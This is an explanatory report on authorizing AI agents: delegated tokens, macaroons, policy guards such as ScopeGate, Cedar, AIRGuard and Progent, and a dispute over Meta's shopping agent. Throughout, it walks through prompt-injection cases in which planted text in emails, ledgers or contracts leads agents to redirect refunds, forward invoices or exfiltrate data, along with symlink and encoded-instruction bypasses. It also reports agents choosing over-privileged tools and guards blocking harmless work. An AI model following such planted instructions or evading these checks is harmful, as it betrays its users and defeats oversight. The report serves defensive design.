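An agent's permissions can also accumulate. When it attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server can specify the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. An agent that started with only `files:read` may later have `files:write` as well. A planted instruction could also trigger such a request, and the user would see the service's genuine consent page.

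MCP's authorization design assumes that a person is at the browser. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, acknowledges that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for an absent user or delegate part of their authority to sub-agents. It lists a standard way to handle both cases as future work.

### Passing on less authority than one has

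When a main agent starts a sub-agent, the easy solution is to give it a copy of the main agent's token. The sub-agent then has all the main agent's authority, even though it does only a small part of the job. It would be better to attenuate the authority, that is, to pass it on in a reduced form.

Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let any holder do this without contacting the server. They rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code. The service has a secret key $K$ and issues a token with an identifier and a signature:

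$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}).$$

To add a restriction $c_1$, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, c_1).$$

The holder then passes on the identifier, the restriction and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$. The next holder can add $c_2$ in the same way, and so on. When someone presents the token, the service recalculates the whole chain from $K$. It accepts the token if the last signature matches and every restriction is satisfied.

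Suppose at 14:00 the main assistant has a token that gives access to the user's contracts and is about to assign a sub-agent to list the deadlines in one of them.

| Who adds the restriction | Restriction | What the token now permits |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service | Folder is "contracts", time is before 18:00 | Reading and editing every contract until 18:00 |
| Main assistant | Action is "read", file is contract-114 | Reading one contract until 18:00 |
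| Main assistant | Time is before 14:10 | Reading one contract for ten minutes |

The sub-agent receives the token in the last row. If it adds a restriction such as "time is before 20:00", nothing changes, because the service requires all the restrictions to hold and 14:10 comes first. If it deletes the 14:10 restriction, it needs the signature from the second row, which it never received and can't calculate. In terms of sets, the permitted actions after $n$ restrictions are

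$$P_n = P_0 \cap C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n,$$

where $C_i$ contains the actions that satisfy restriction $i$. An intersection can never be larger than any of the sets that go into it.

Suppose the contract contains a planted instruction to delete the other contracts. The sub-agent may accept the instruction, but its token doesn't permit deletion. An outsider who obtained the token could only read this one contract, and only until 14:10. However, the sub-agent can still return a false list of deadlines to the main assistant, which has permission to edit every contract. The restrictions on delegated authority don't apply to the text a sub-agent returns.

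A service needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons. Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and each holder can append another signed block of restrictions. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the chain without being able to issue tokens. Signed warrants can use a similar chain and can also name the public key of the agent allowed to use them, so a stolen copy is useless without that agent's private key.

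Token exchange can also produce a token with fewer permissions, but the holder must ask the authorization server each time. The server can log or refuse the request, an advantage over tokens that holders can pass along without telling anyone. However, the server's own policy determines what it issues, so the reduction depends on trusting the server's operator, whereas with a macaroon it is guaranteed cryptographically. A draft by Kumar (2026), an individual submission to the IETF, proposes rules for attenuated delegation through token exchange.

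A grant should also specify whether the agent may delegate. A person who lets her assistant file a tax return may not want it to pass the job to another company's agent. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank says every grant should record this, along with the principal, the permitted acts and their limits.

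### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

A macaroon loses authority when a holder passes it on with a new restriction. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes that an agent should also lose authority as it works. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and sells security services, published the model as a reference architecture. The model specifies what its parts must guarantee but not the exact messages they exchange.

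Before the agent starts, the system sets a ceiling on what it may do in the task. The ceiling includes only what is allowed by all of the following: a template that a person approved for this kind of task, the user's authority, the agent service's authority and the data owner's rules. The agent gets a credential that expires when the task ends, and software outside the model checks every action against the ceiling. Nobody can raise the ceiling during the task, so an action beyond it requires a new task with its own ceiling.

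Some events lower the ceiling further, through a mechanism that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, the agent is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the processor's report arrives, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk before showing the model the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but both the tool software and the network block the attempt.

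In this example, the attack required an operation that the agent was originally permitted to perform, so a fixed ceiling would have allowed it. The ratchet stopped it because the company had decided beforehand that nobody who has seen the report needs to contact the processor. The same rule would also have stopped the agent from legitimately querying a wrong entry. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will deny harmless activity, and that the model can't prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over. The example describes a design and doesn't measure how many attacks or legitimate tasks such a system would block.

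Silverlock also admits there is a case he can't solve. Suppose an agent serves a team in which Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. Alice asks for a summary that draws on the data, and Bob then asks a question about the same thread. Using only what both may see makes the agent less useful to Alice, but using everything may leak the figures to Bob. A delegation token can name both people, but it can't record who was entitled to each fact in the model's context. He knows of no widely deployed system that handles this from end to end.

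### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Many standards for agents have been proposed, but few are finished. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), from June, record that George Fletcher had asked Claude to help find drafts and had collected more than 70 links on agents and delegation, which he said was too much for one person to read. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) also reports more than 70 individual drafts proposed for the OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit an individual draft, but it becomes the group's work only if the group adopts it.

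The group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. On September 14 it discussed an alternative to DPoP that would use a different standard for signing requests. Flanagan stresses that discussing a proposal doesn't mean accepting it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) recounts that how to identify agents came up again at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco. It was discussed in the OAuth group, in a group on the identity of running software, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation. She found much of the discussion familiar from decades of work on authorization and privacy, and asks why people want to identify agents.

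The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has published a white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine mentions it alongside OIDC-A, a draft extension that would add agent-specific details and delegation chains to OpenID Connect. A white paper can describe problems and recommend solutions, but it isn't a protocol that services can implement.

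| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693, 8707, 9396 and 9449 | Token exchange, resource indicators, rich authorization requests, DPoP | Published by the IETF |
| OAuth 2.1 | An updated version of the core protocol | Draft adopted by the OAuth group |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | OAuth for agents' tools | Current version, optional |
| AAuth | Identity and permissions for individual agents | Individual draft |
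| OIDC-A | Agent details in OpenID Connect | Draft extension |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Consumer agents at other companies' sites | Draft 0.1, from Meta and Sierra |
| Agent Access Model | Permissions for one task | One company's reference architecture |

Even MCP's current rules build on OAuth 2.1, which the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* still lists as a draft. Publication doesn't guarantee use, since a service can support OAuth for years without ever accepting a rich authorization request.

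The finished standards will probably look a lot like OAuth. NIST received around 650 responses to its concept paper on agent identity. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, as saying that more people want to extend existing standards than start again. Extending OAuth seems sensible for simple cases, but it is less clear that this will be enough for an agent that serves two people at once.

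### Amazon blocks Meta's shopping agent

Inside one company, an administrator can decide which identity provider everyone trusts and what an agent's credentials look like. Two companies have to agree on both, and in September 2026 Amazon and Meta had not. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from making purchases on its site.

In Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the dispute, Amazon says that Meta never requested access, that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and that it doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing. Amazon's terms require agents to do so with a line of text in their web requests, which Muse doesn't send. Meta replies that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads.

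Meta's reply addresses the danger that a planted instruction could extract the customer's password, because the model has never seen it. But Amazon still gets no evidence that the customer delegated anything. If Muse logs in as the customer, Amazon can't tell from the login whether she or her agent placed an order, or whether she authorized this purchase or only a search for prices. If the order is wrong, the log still records it as hers.

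The line of text that Amazon demands wouldn't settle these questions either. Any program can send it or leave it out, and it contains no proof that a customer delegated anything. The opinion piece compares it to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. For Amazon to check the delegation, Muse would have to present a credential that identifies the agent, names the customer and lists what she permitted, and Amazon would have to trust its issuer. South and colleagues had described such a credential more than a year earlier, but the two companies had no shared protocol for it.

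In October, JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents, including Muse, from directly accessing customer accounts. That same month, Meta and the AI agent company Sierra published the first draft of their Personal Agent Protocol. According to Help Net Security, a business could use it to publish the addresses where agents should connect, verify which agent is making a request, and issue a session that works only with that agent's key.

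Such a protocol would make cooperation easier, but it wouldn't oblige Amazon to accept Muse. A shop may have commercial reasons to keep another company's agent out, even if the agent identifies itself well. The protocol would at least let the shop refuse a particular agent or kind of purchase without having to guess from traffic patterns which visitors are software.

### What a valid token proves

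Even if every agent had its own identity, every token were short-lived and tied to a key, and every service checked the audience and the scope, the seventh email could still get the user's invoice forwarded to a stranger. The mail service would receive a genuine token from the right agent, acting for the right user, with permission to send mail.

A valid token proves that someone delegated authority, but not that a particular use of that authority serves the person who delegated it. According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, raised the concern at an industry conference that an agent can show a valid login although nobody has verified its specific intent. Eichholtzer, assessing the systems that governments use, rates authentication of the person who approves an action as strong, but describes confirmation that a specific action falls within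 an agent's authority as still "to be built". Even that confirmation would compare the action only with the recorded grant.

A narrower grant, such as one that allows mail only to the user's accountant, leaves less room for misuse. Payment systems apply the same idea by requiring a customer to sign for a particular purchase. But if the assistant fills in the accountant's address from a false change-of-address notice, it will request permission to send mail to the attacker. The user, who has no reason to doubt the address, may well approve.

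## What is checked when an agent calls a tool?

A token records a general permission, such as issuing refunds. Before a tool call takes effect, software can check the particular values in it, such as an amount and an account number.

Take an online shop whose support agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. One email asks the shop to pay the refund for order A-2207 into the customer's new account, but the sender is an impostor. The model takes the email at face value and emits this call:

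```
issue_refund(
  order       = "A-2207",
  amount      = 40.00,
  destination = "acct_ATTACKER_999"
)
```

The shop can apply three kinds of check:

- Tool exposure determines which tools the agent can call at all. The shop wants its support agent to issue refunds, so the call passes.
- Type validation compares the arguments with the format that the tool declares. The order and the destination are text and the amount is a number, so the call passes again.
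- Per-call authorization determines whether this agent may send this amount to this account for this order. The shop's records show that the customer paid from a different account, so the call fails.

With only the tool list and the type check, nothing but the model's own output determines who gets the money.

Controlling tool exposure is still worthwhile, as the AgentDojo experiment showed, but it's easy to get wrong. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiding a tool from the model achieves little if the application would still run a call to it. Taking tools away from one agent also doesn't help much if its text goes straight to another agent that has them. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one agent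 could only decode text, and software automatically passed its output to a second agent that could create files. The paper lists encoded instructions among the attacks that exposed weak authorization between components.

### What three frameworks do by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the agent loop. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe that lets agents use its services. He asked whether each framework checks the actual argument values in the model's tool call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. He read the public source code and recorded which commits (saved snapshots of the code) he used, so anyone can check his reading against the same code.

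| Framework | Version audited | What happens to a call by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain / LangGraph | 00ad96c / bdb323e | The framework finds the tool by name, usually validates the input's format, and runs it |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23 (520aa4e) | The framework checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | A list of actions and the key's scope set outer limits, and the toolkit forwards the model's amount, customer and other values |

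All three frameworks control which tools they expose to the model, but none checks by default whether a call's argument values are authorized. In LangChain, a developer can attach a callback that observes each call, but its return value doesn't reliably block the call. If the model calls a nonexistent tool, LlamaIndex sends it a "not found" message and doesn't treat the call as a security event.

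To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output with a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the simulated payment system recorded the change. How much this matters depends on how often models make such calls. In his companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagships. These rates count attempts, not completed actions, and he wrote all the test scenarios himself.

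The audit describes default behavior, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in the usual sense. Developers can add the missing check, but nobody has counted how many do. He also couldn't see what Stripe's servers do with a call after it leaves the toolkit.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about three frameworks, of which only LangGraph was also in the June audit. Dantuluri and Sundi, who both work for VotalAI, a company that sells a guard for agents, ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found no built-in authorization in any of them, but fairly add that none of the three is presented as an authorization system. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which promotes the company's own toolkit, similarly criticizes the Model Context Protocol for having no built-in point where a policy applies before a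 call runs.

### How ScopeGate checks a call

Mellafe Zuvic also published a guard called ScopeGate. It receives the proposed call and some trusted context from the application, and returns either "allow" or "deny". No model takes part in the decision. The checks run in this order:

1. The tool must be in the policy. This also stops calls to misspelled or newly discovered tools.
2. Each restricted argument must have a value on its list. In the test policy, the only approved account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so `acct_ATTACKER_999` fails here.
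3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key, the application must have supplied one. This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request, so that an agent stuck in a loop doesn't pay the same refund twenty times.
5. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check. Anything else leads to a denial, including an error in ScopeGate itself.

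An early prototype got the third check wrong. Computers represent some undefined results, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called NaN, "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A natural way to write the check is to deny the call if the amount is greater than 500. Because "NaN > 500" is false, that rule lets the call through. The corrected version allows the call only if

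$$\text{amount is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le \text{amount} \le 500.$$

This condition is also false for NaN, but a false result now means denial. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a single comparison.

Mellafe Zuvic's own tests found the bug. They make 48 fixed attempts to get an unauthorized call past ScopeGate using invisible characters, look-alike letters, wrong types and odd amounts, and none works against the current version. In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 had 40 rounds and saw the reason for each denial before trying again. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate denied, 9 malformed attempts, and 2 harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 harmless control calls.

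These results come from small samples and simulated payments, and the one independent author who reported them also wrote the guard and the fixed attacks. He had already used those attacks to repair the guard, so a perfect score on them partly confirms that the repair worked. Ten controls are also too few to rule out wrongful denials, since a guard that wrongly denied one legitimate call in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

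A better reason for confidence is that the algorithm is about twenty lines long and anyone can read it. The wording of an email can't make the program accept an account that isn't on the list. ScopeGate therefore differs from the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, which all depended on a model's judgment.

The algorithm checks only the arguments that somebody thought to restrict, so a forgotten one can take any value. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so a hundred different refunds of $499 would all pass a $500 limit. Surapani and colleagues found a similar gap for information. None of the mechanisms they reviewed uses the purpose of the task to limit what an agent can piece together from many permitted reads.

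### Rules that the model can't change

The email in the refund example changed the destination in the call, but it couldn't change the list of approved accounts, because the shop's staff wrote that list and the model can't edit it. If the model could add accounts, the same email might get the model to approve the attacker's account and then pay it.

For this reason Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. Indirect routes are easy to overlook. For example, a mail assistant might be allowed to write only to addresses in the user's contacts, but also have a tool that adds contacts. An attacker can then get around the rule by putting two instructions in the seventh email, one to add the attacker's address to the contacts and another to forward the invoice. To prevent this, the developer has to check recipients against a list that the agent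 can't edit.

The agent also must not be able to choose which policy applies to it. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call separately from the arguments, and the guard uses that identity to select the rules. The data's owner sets the maximum permission, and the agent's builder can only narrow it.

Mellafe Zuvic's requirement excludes even a model that drafts rules before the agent starts, whereas South and colleagues would let a model translate a user's wishes into rules for the user to review. Mellafe Zuvic's version is safer but requires more human work, and it may be stricter than necessary when the drafting model has read nothing from strangers and a competent person checks the result. Letting a model write new rules for each task is harder to justify.

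### One rule in a policy language

A developer can write these checks in ordinary code, but then the rules end up scattered through the application. A policy language keeps them in one place, where a security team can read them without reading the rest of the code. Two common choices are Cedar, which Amazon's cloud business AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* names both as ways to deny tool calls by default. It summarizes guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization.

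Here is a Cedar rule for refunds, simplified from an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*:

```
permit (
  principal == User::"John",
  action    == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource  == Gateway::"shop"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The part in parentheses specifies who may do what and where, and the `when` clause adds a condition on the call's arguments. Cedar denies any call that no `permit` rule matches. It also has `forbid` rules, which always override `permit` rules, so a company can suspend all refunds during a fraud investigation by adding one `forbid` rule without changing the others.

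AWS describes the requirement as a limit of $500 or less, but the rule refuses a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless. For the shop, it matters more that the rule doesn't mention the payee. If the support agent acts for John, the $40 refund to `acct_ATTACKER_999` satisfies every condition. The shop would need a longer one:

```
when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.input.destination == context.order.paid_from
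};
```

The model supplies everything under `context.input`, but the guard has to fill in `context.order` itself by looking up the order in the shop's database. A fixed list would be enough to protect one merchant's payout account, but a shop with thousands of customers can't list every correct payee in advance. The correct payee depends on the order, so the guard can check it reliably only if it has access to accurate order records.

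Open Policy Agent evaluates rules against supplied data in much the same way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that collects the data and carries out the decision, while the policy only computes it. Because of this separation, staff can test a rule on invented cases or rerun an old decision to find the reason for it.

### Where to put the guard

The same rule can run in several places, but the information available to it depends on the place. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six placements, which reduce to four main ones.

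| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's application | The tool, its arguments, the user's task and the earlier steps | Calls that don't go through the application's own guard |
| A proxy or gateway in front of the tools | The tool, its arguments, the token and the response | The task and what the agent has read, unless the application passes them on |
| The receiving service | The final operation and the service's own records | Usually everything except whose credential the call uses |
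| An operating-system sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | The meaning of an action such as a refund |

Surapani and colleagues trace one attack through these places. A user asks her assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send her salary information to an outside address. If a guard in the application tracks the task and what the agent has read, it can block the email, because the user asked only for a summary. A gateway in front of the mail service receives a valid token and an external recipient. Without more context, it must either block all external mail or let this message through.

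So the guard inside the application has the best information, but it is also the easiest to bypass or misconfigure. The documentation for one such product, Arcjet's *LangChain agent guard*, warns that tools without a policy run unguarded. It matches policies to tools by name, so a developer who renames a tool can accidentally remove its protection. (The product can catch this if the developer also gives it the full list of tools.)

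A gateway is harder to forget because many agents share it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) recommends keeping the rules for all of them in one policy file at the gateway, much as a database enforces its own permissions instead of relying on each application to do so. A gateway can also filter the data a tool returns. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, it can remove a customer's card number from a record before the model receives it. The model then can't copy the number into a later email, though it can sometimes reconstruct a hidden value from other information. Denials can also leak information, which is the subject of *Causality Laundering* (2026). An agent that learns why each call failed can work out the policy by trial and error, so Millstone and colleagues return only a generic failure.

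Operators must also decide whether a gateway lets calls through or refuses them when the policy service is down. Letting them through keeps agents working but removes the protection.

The receiving service has little information about the task, but it makes the final decision on whether to carry out the call. If a payment service sends refunds only to the account that paid, the attack on order A-2207 fails even if the shop forgot to install a guard. This works for rules that hold for every customer, but it doesn't help with mail, where nearly any recipient could be legitimate.

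A sandbox limits what a program can access or change. It can stop an agent from deleting the whole disk, as Surapani and colleagues note, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. Sandboxes do help when checks on file names fail. Lazer and colleagues gave agents a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The link pointed to a harmless report when the application checked it, but the researchers redirected it to a private file outside the permitted folder before the agent read it. They list such outdated checks among the weaknesses they found. Redirecting the link can't expose private files if the sandbox contains none.

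No single place has both the full context and full control, so Surapani and colleagues recommend checking calls in several. Simple checks are rarely too slow to use. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, and a model takes far longer to produce the call. Surapani and colleagues estimate that more elaborate checks, which reason about the task and the origin of the data, could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and that adds up over hundreds of calls.

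### Rules in the prompt compared with a guard outside the model

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same policy both with a guard and as rules written into the model's instructions, which would be much easier to set up.

AIRGuard converts each proposed tool call into a standard form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorizes the action. For example, a document can suggest a recipient for an email but can't authorize sending it. For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. The estimate can make the decision stricter, but it can't permit an action the policy doesn't cover. Besides allowing or blocking a call, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect a script before running it, or run the script in a sandbox.

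In the prompt-only version, the model received the policy as text and nothing enforced it. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and was tested on 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks from the DTAP-150 benchmark.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks with clear overreaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% | 0% |
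| Policy enforced outside the model | 4% | 75% | 6% |

The fall from 22% to 17% is only five tasks and could easily be chance, but the fall to 4% is too large for that. The prompt did not reduce usefulness, while the guard reduced it by eleven percentage points. A judge model found clear overreaction in only about half that many cases, so the guard's other failures must have been less obvious than a plain refusal.

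This is good evidence that enforcement matters more than wording, but it doesn't show that guards outside the model are reliable. AIRGuard depends partly on recognizing risk. On a second benchmark, AgentTrap, Qin and colleagues examined the 17 attacks that still succeeded against two GPT models, and in 11 of them the guard failed to recognize the decisive action as dangerous. They used ready-made attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the guard might do better.

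### Do strict rules make agents less useful?

In nearly every test so far, checking tool calls has also reduced the number of harmless tasks that agents complete. AIRGuard lowered the share of harmless DTAP-150 tasks completed by 11 to 18 percentage points on four models, although the drop on AgentTrap was 4 points or less. In one AgentTrap case, the agent was supposed to prepare a presentation, but the helper script it needed contained an attack. AIRGuard blocked the agent from running anything, so the attack failed and the user got no presentation.

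*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that full enforcement reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero but also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool. For those requests, removing the privileged tools would have had the same effect. A report that a guard stopped all attacks is therefore hard to evaluate without the number of legitimate tasks it also stopped.

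Millstone and colleagues offer the best reply to this objection. They tested agents on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to manage work requests. All the agents had the rules in their prompts. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model or the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. With the guard, failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2% of the main trials, but the share of trials in which the agent did what it was asked also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

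In many of the successful trials without the guard, the agent had exposed protected data, so Millstone and colleagues also counted the trials in which it completed permitted work without exposing anything. By that measure, the guard improved results by about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). A hospital or a bank would probably prefer this measure, since it can't use an answer that leaks a patient's or customer's record. Someone whose agent handles only public data would care more about the drop to 60.9%.

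The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a more complex version of the guard than the released prototype. With the guard in place, four answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed from other information. In another trial, the agent inferred something from the number of filtered rows.

A guard can also return a record without its secret fields instead of refusing the whole call, or apply strict rules only to actions that are hard to undo. AWS and SANS recommend letting low-impact actions run unattended and sending high-impact ones to a person, though this review helps only if the person can judge the actions.

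Sometimes a narrower tool makes the rule unnecessary. The shop could replace `issue_refund` with a tool that accepts only an order number and an amount, and have its own code return the money to the account that paid. The agent can still issue ordinary refunds, but the model no longer chooses where the money goes. A customer who has closed that account will have to contact staff. The shop can build such a tool because it knows in advance what a refund should look like, but the developer of a general assistant often doesn't know what users will ask for.

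## Who writes the rules for a task nobody foresaw?

The staff of an online shop can write the rules for a refund agent in an afternoon, because the agent does one job. A general assistant may summarize a user's mail and later send out her invoices. It has to send email to deliver the invoices, but an email sent while it is summarizing her mail is probably data theft. Rules that cover both tasks have to allow outgoing mail, so they stop few attacks. Stricter rules written for one task get in the way of the next, and no company can have a security expert write new ones for every request.

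Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, demonstrated both problems in a small experiment at Google. They gave an agent on a Linux machine 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed none under a fixed policy that forbade every change, because each task required writing something. It completed 12.2 tasks on average under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, but that policy didn't stop it from following an instruction in a planted message to forward mail.

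### Drafting the rules before reading the mail

In Conseca, a language model writes new rules for each request before the agent opens any email or file. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and any other information the developer trusts. In the prototype, this trusted information includes the date, the user's name, the email addresses in use, and the names of files and folders. The agent then reads whatever it needs, and ordinary code checks each action against the finished rules.

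When Alice asked for her unread work emails and for replies to the urgent ones, the model produced rules that amount to this:

```
send_email     allowed if the sender is alice
               and the recipient's address is at work.com
               and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email   never allowed
```

Each rule comes with a plain-language reason, such as "the task involves no deletion", so that a person can audit it. The model wrote the rules before anyone opened the emails, so the emails can't change them. But the third condition rests on a guess about something Alice never said. If a colleague writes "Server down since six" and Alice's agent replies under the same subject, that condition blocks the reply.

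With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, about as many as under the permissive policy and two fewer than with no policy. The planted email came from an employee who wanted all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities forwarded to him. Without Conseca, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize her mail. Conseca denied the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but one planted email and 20 tasks written for the study aren't enough to estimate how often the method would fail.

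Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the approach doesn't work for some requests. If a user asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the drafting model can't determine which actions to allow because it can't read the email, so it must either allow too much or block the work.

Even the trusted information may contain text from strangers. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to hold instructions. File names could cause the same problem, since an attachment the agent saved may still have the name its sender chose.

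*Beyond OAuth* (2026) also derives permissions from the user's task. Its system, PAUTH, authorizes an operation together with the argument values the task implies. The paper reports that PAUTH admitted every harmless task and blocked every hostile call, both in AgentDojo and in a separate deployment. Independent tests would make these results more convincing.

### Computing the smallest permission

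Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) designed *MiniScope* to keep language models out of rule-writing altogether. It uses the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish for OAuth. If one scope covers more tools than another, MiniScope treats it as broader and more sensitive. The agent submits its plan for the user's request, and MiniScope uses integer programming, a standard optimization method, to find the least sensitive combination of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The user then approves any scope she hasn't already granted. MiniScope holds her credentials itself and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

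Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could do the same job by having several models pick the smallest set of permissions for synthetic requests across ten real applications. Commercial models found the smallest set for 70% to 83% of requests, and open models for only 20% to 34%. MiniScope was also much faster. But it doesn't protect against misuse within a scope, such as sending mail to an attacker's address.

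The solver also minimizes permissions for the agent's plan, which may require more access than the task does. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents frequently choose tools with higher privileges than necessary. If a plan uses a tool that can edit files where a read-only tool would do, MiniScope correctly computes the smallest permission for that plan, but it still includes edit access, and the user is the only safeguard against it.

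Even a fixed task may have no smallest permission. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) checked the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Two Google scopes each let an agent read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a database service. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including BigQuery's write operations. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about unwanted changes or about leaks.

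Such ties occurred in 30% to 33% of the tasks that Xu generated from Microsoft's table for its Graph interface, but in only 3.2% of the tasks based on how Google groups its operations. Rates for real requests may differ. MiniScope breaks ties with its cost model, and Xu points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the optimum is unique. Xu would rather show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

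A permission can also outlast the task the user granted it for. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user gets tired of permission prompts and chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. Later, an attack makes the agent search her home directory and email what it finds. The software allows the search because she has already approved the tool.

### Progent's rules

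The manager's email requires a policy that can change as the agent learns more, without letting a stranger's text change it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to provide one with *Progent*, which places a check between the agent and its tools. A language model drafts the policy, then proposes changes to it during the task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each one names a tool, specifies whether it allows or forbids calls to that tool, and can add conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule can allow `send_money` only for amounts below 100, or only for recipients on a list. Progent decides on a call as follows:

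1. It selects the rules for the tool in question.
2. It checks the `forbid` rules first. If one matches, it blocks the call.
3. It then checks the `allow` rules. If one matches, the call goes ahead.
4. If nothing matches, it blocks the call.

The last step is a fail-safe default. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. Shi and colleagues normally use the error message, which includes the reason the call failed and a reminder of the user's task, so that the agent can try something else.

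After a tool call, Progent uses a model to check whether the policy might need to change. This model receives the user's request and the call but not the result, so text in the result can't influence this check. If the policy might need to change, a model drafts a new one using everything available, including the result. Injected text could influence this draft, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one before applying it.

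### The to-do email, policy by policy

Suppose a user asks her agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The email says to summarize her recent emails and post the summary to her Slack. One of those recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. Shi and colleagues follow the policy through five steps.

| Policy | What the agent tries under it | What the policy allows | How it differs from the previous policy |
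|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Searches for the to-do email | Only a search with that sender and subject | First draft, from the user's request alone |
| P2 | Looks up the user's Slack details | Also reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion, which needs approval |
| P3 | Reads the 20 most recent emails | The same tools, but Slack messages only to "alice", the user's own handle | Narrowing, which takes effect automatically |
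| P4 | Tries to send the inbox to eve@evil.com | The same as P3, so Progent blocks the call | No change |
| P5 | Sends the summary to "alice" on Slack | The same as P4, so the message goes out | No change |

P4 stays the same as P3 if the drafting model identifies the attack and proposes no new permission. If the attack leads the model to propose adding `send_email`, Progent detects the expansion and requires approval. P4 then stays the same only if the approver refuses.

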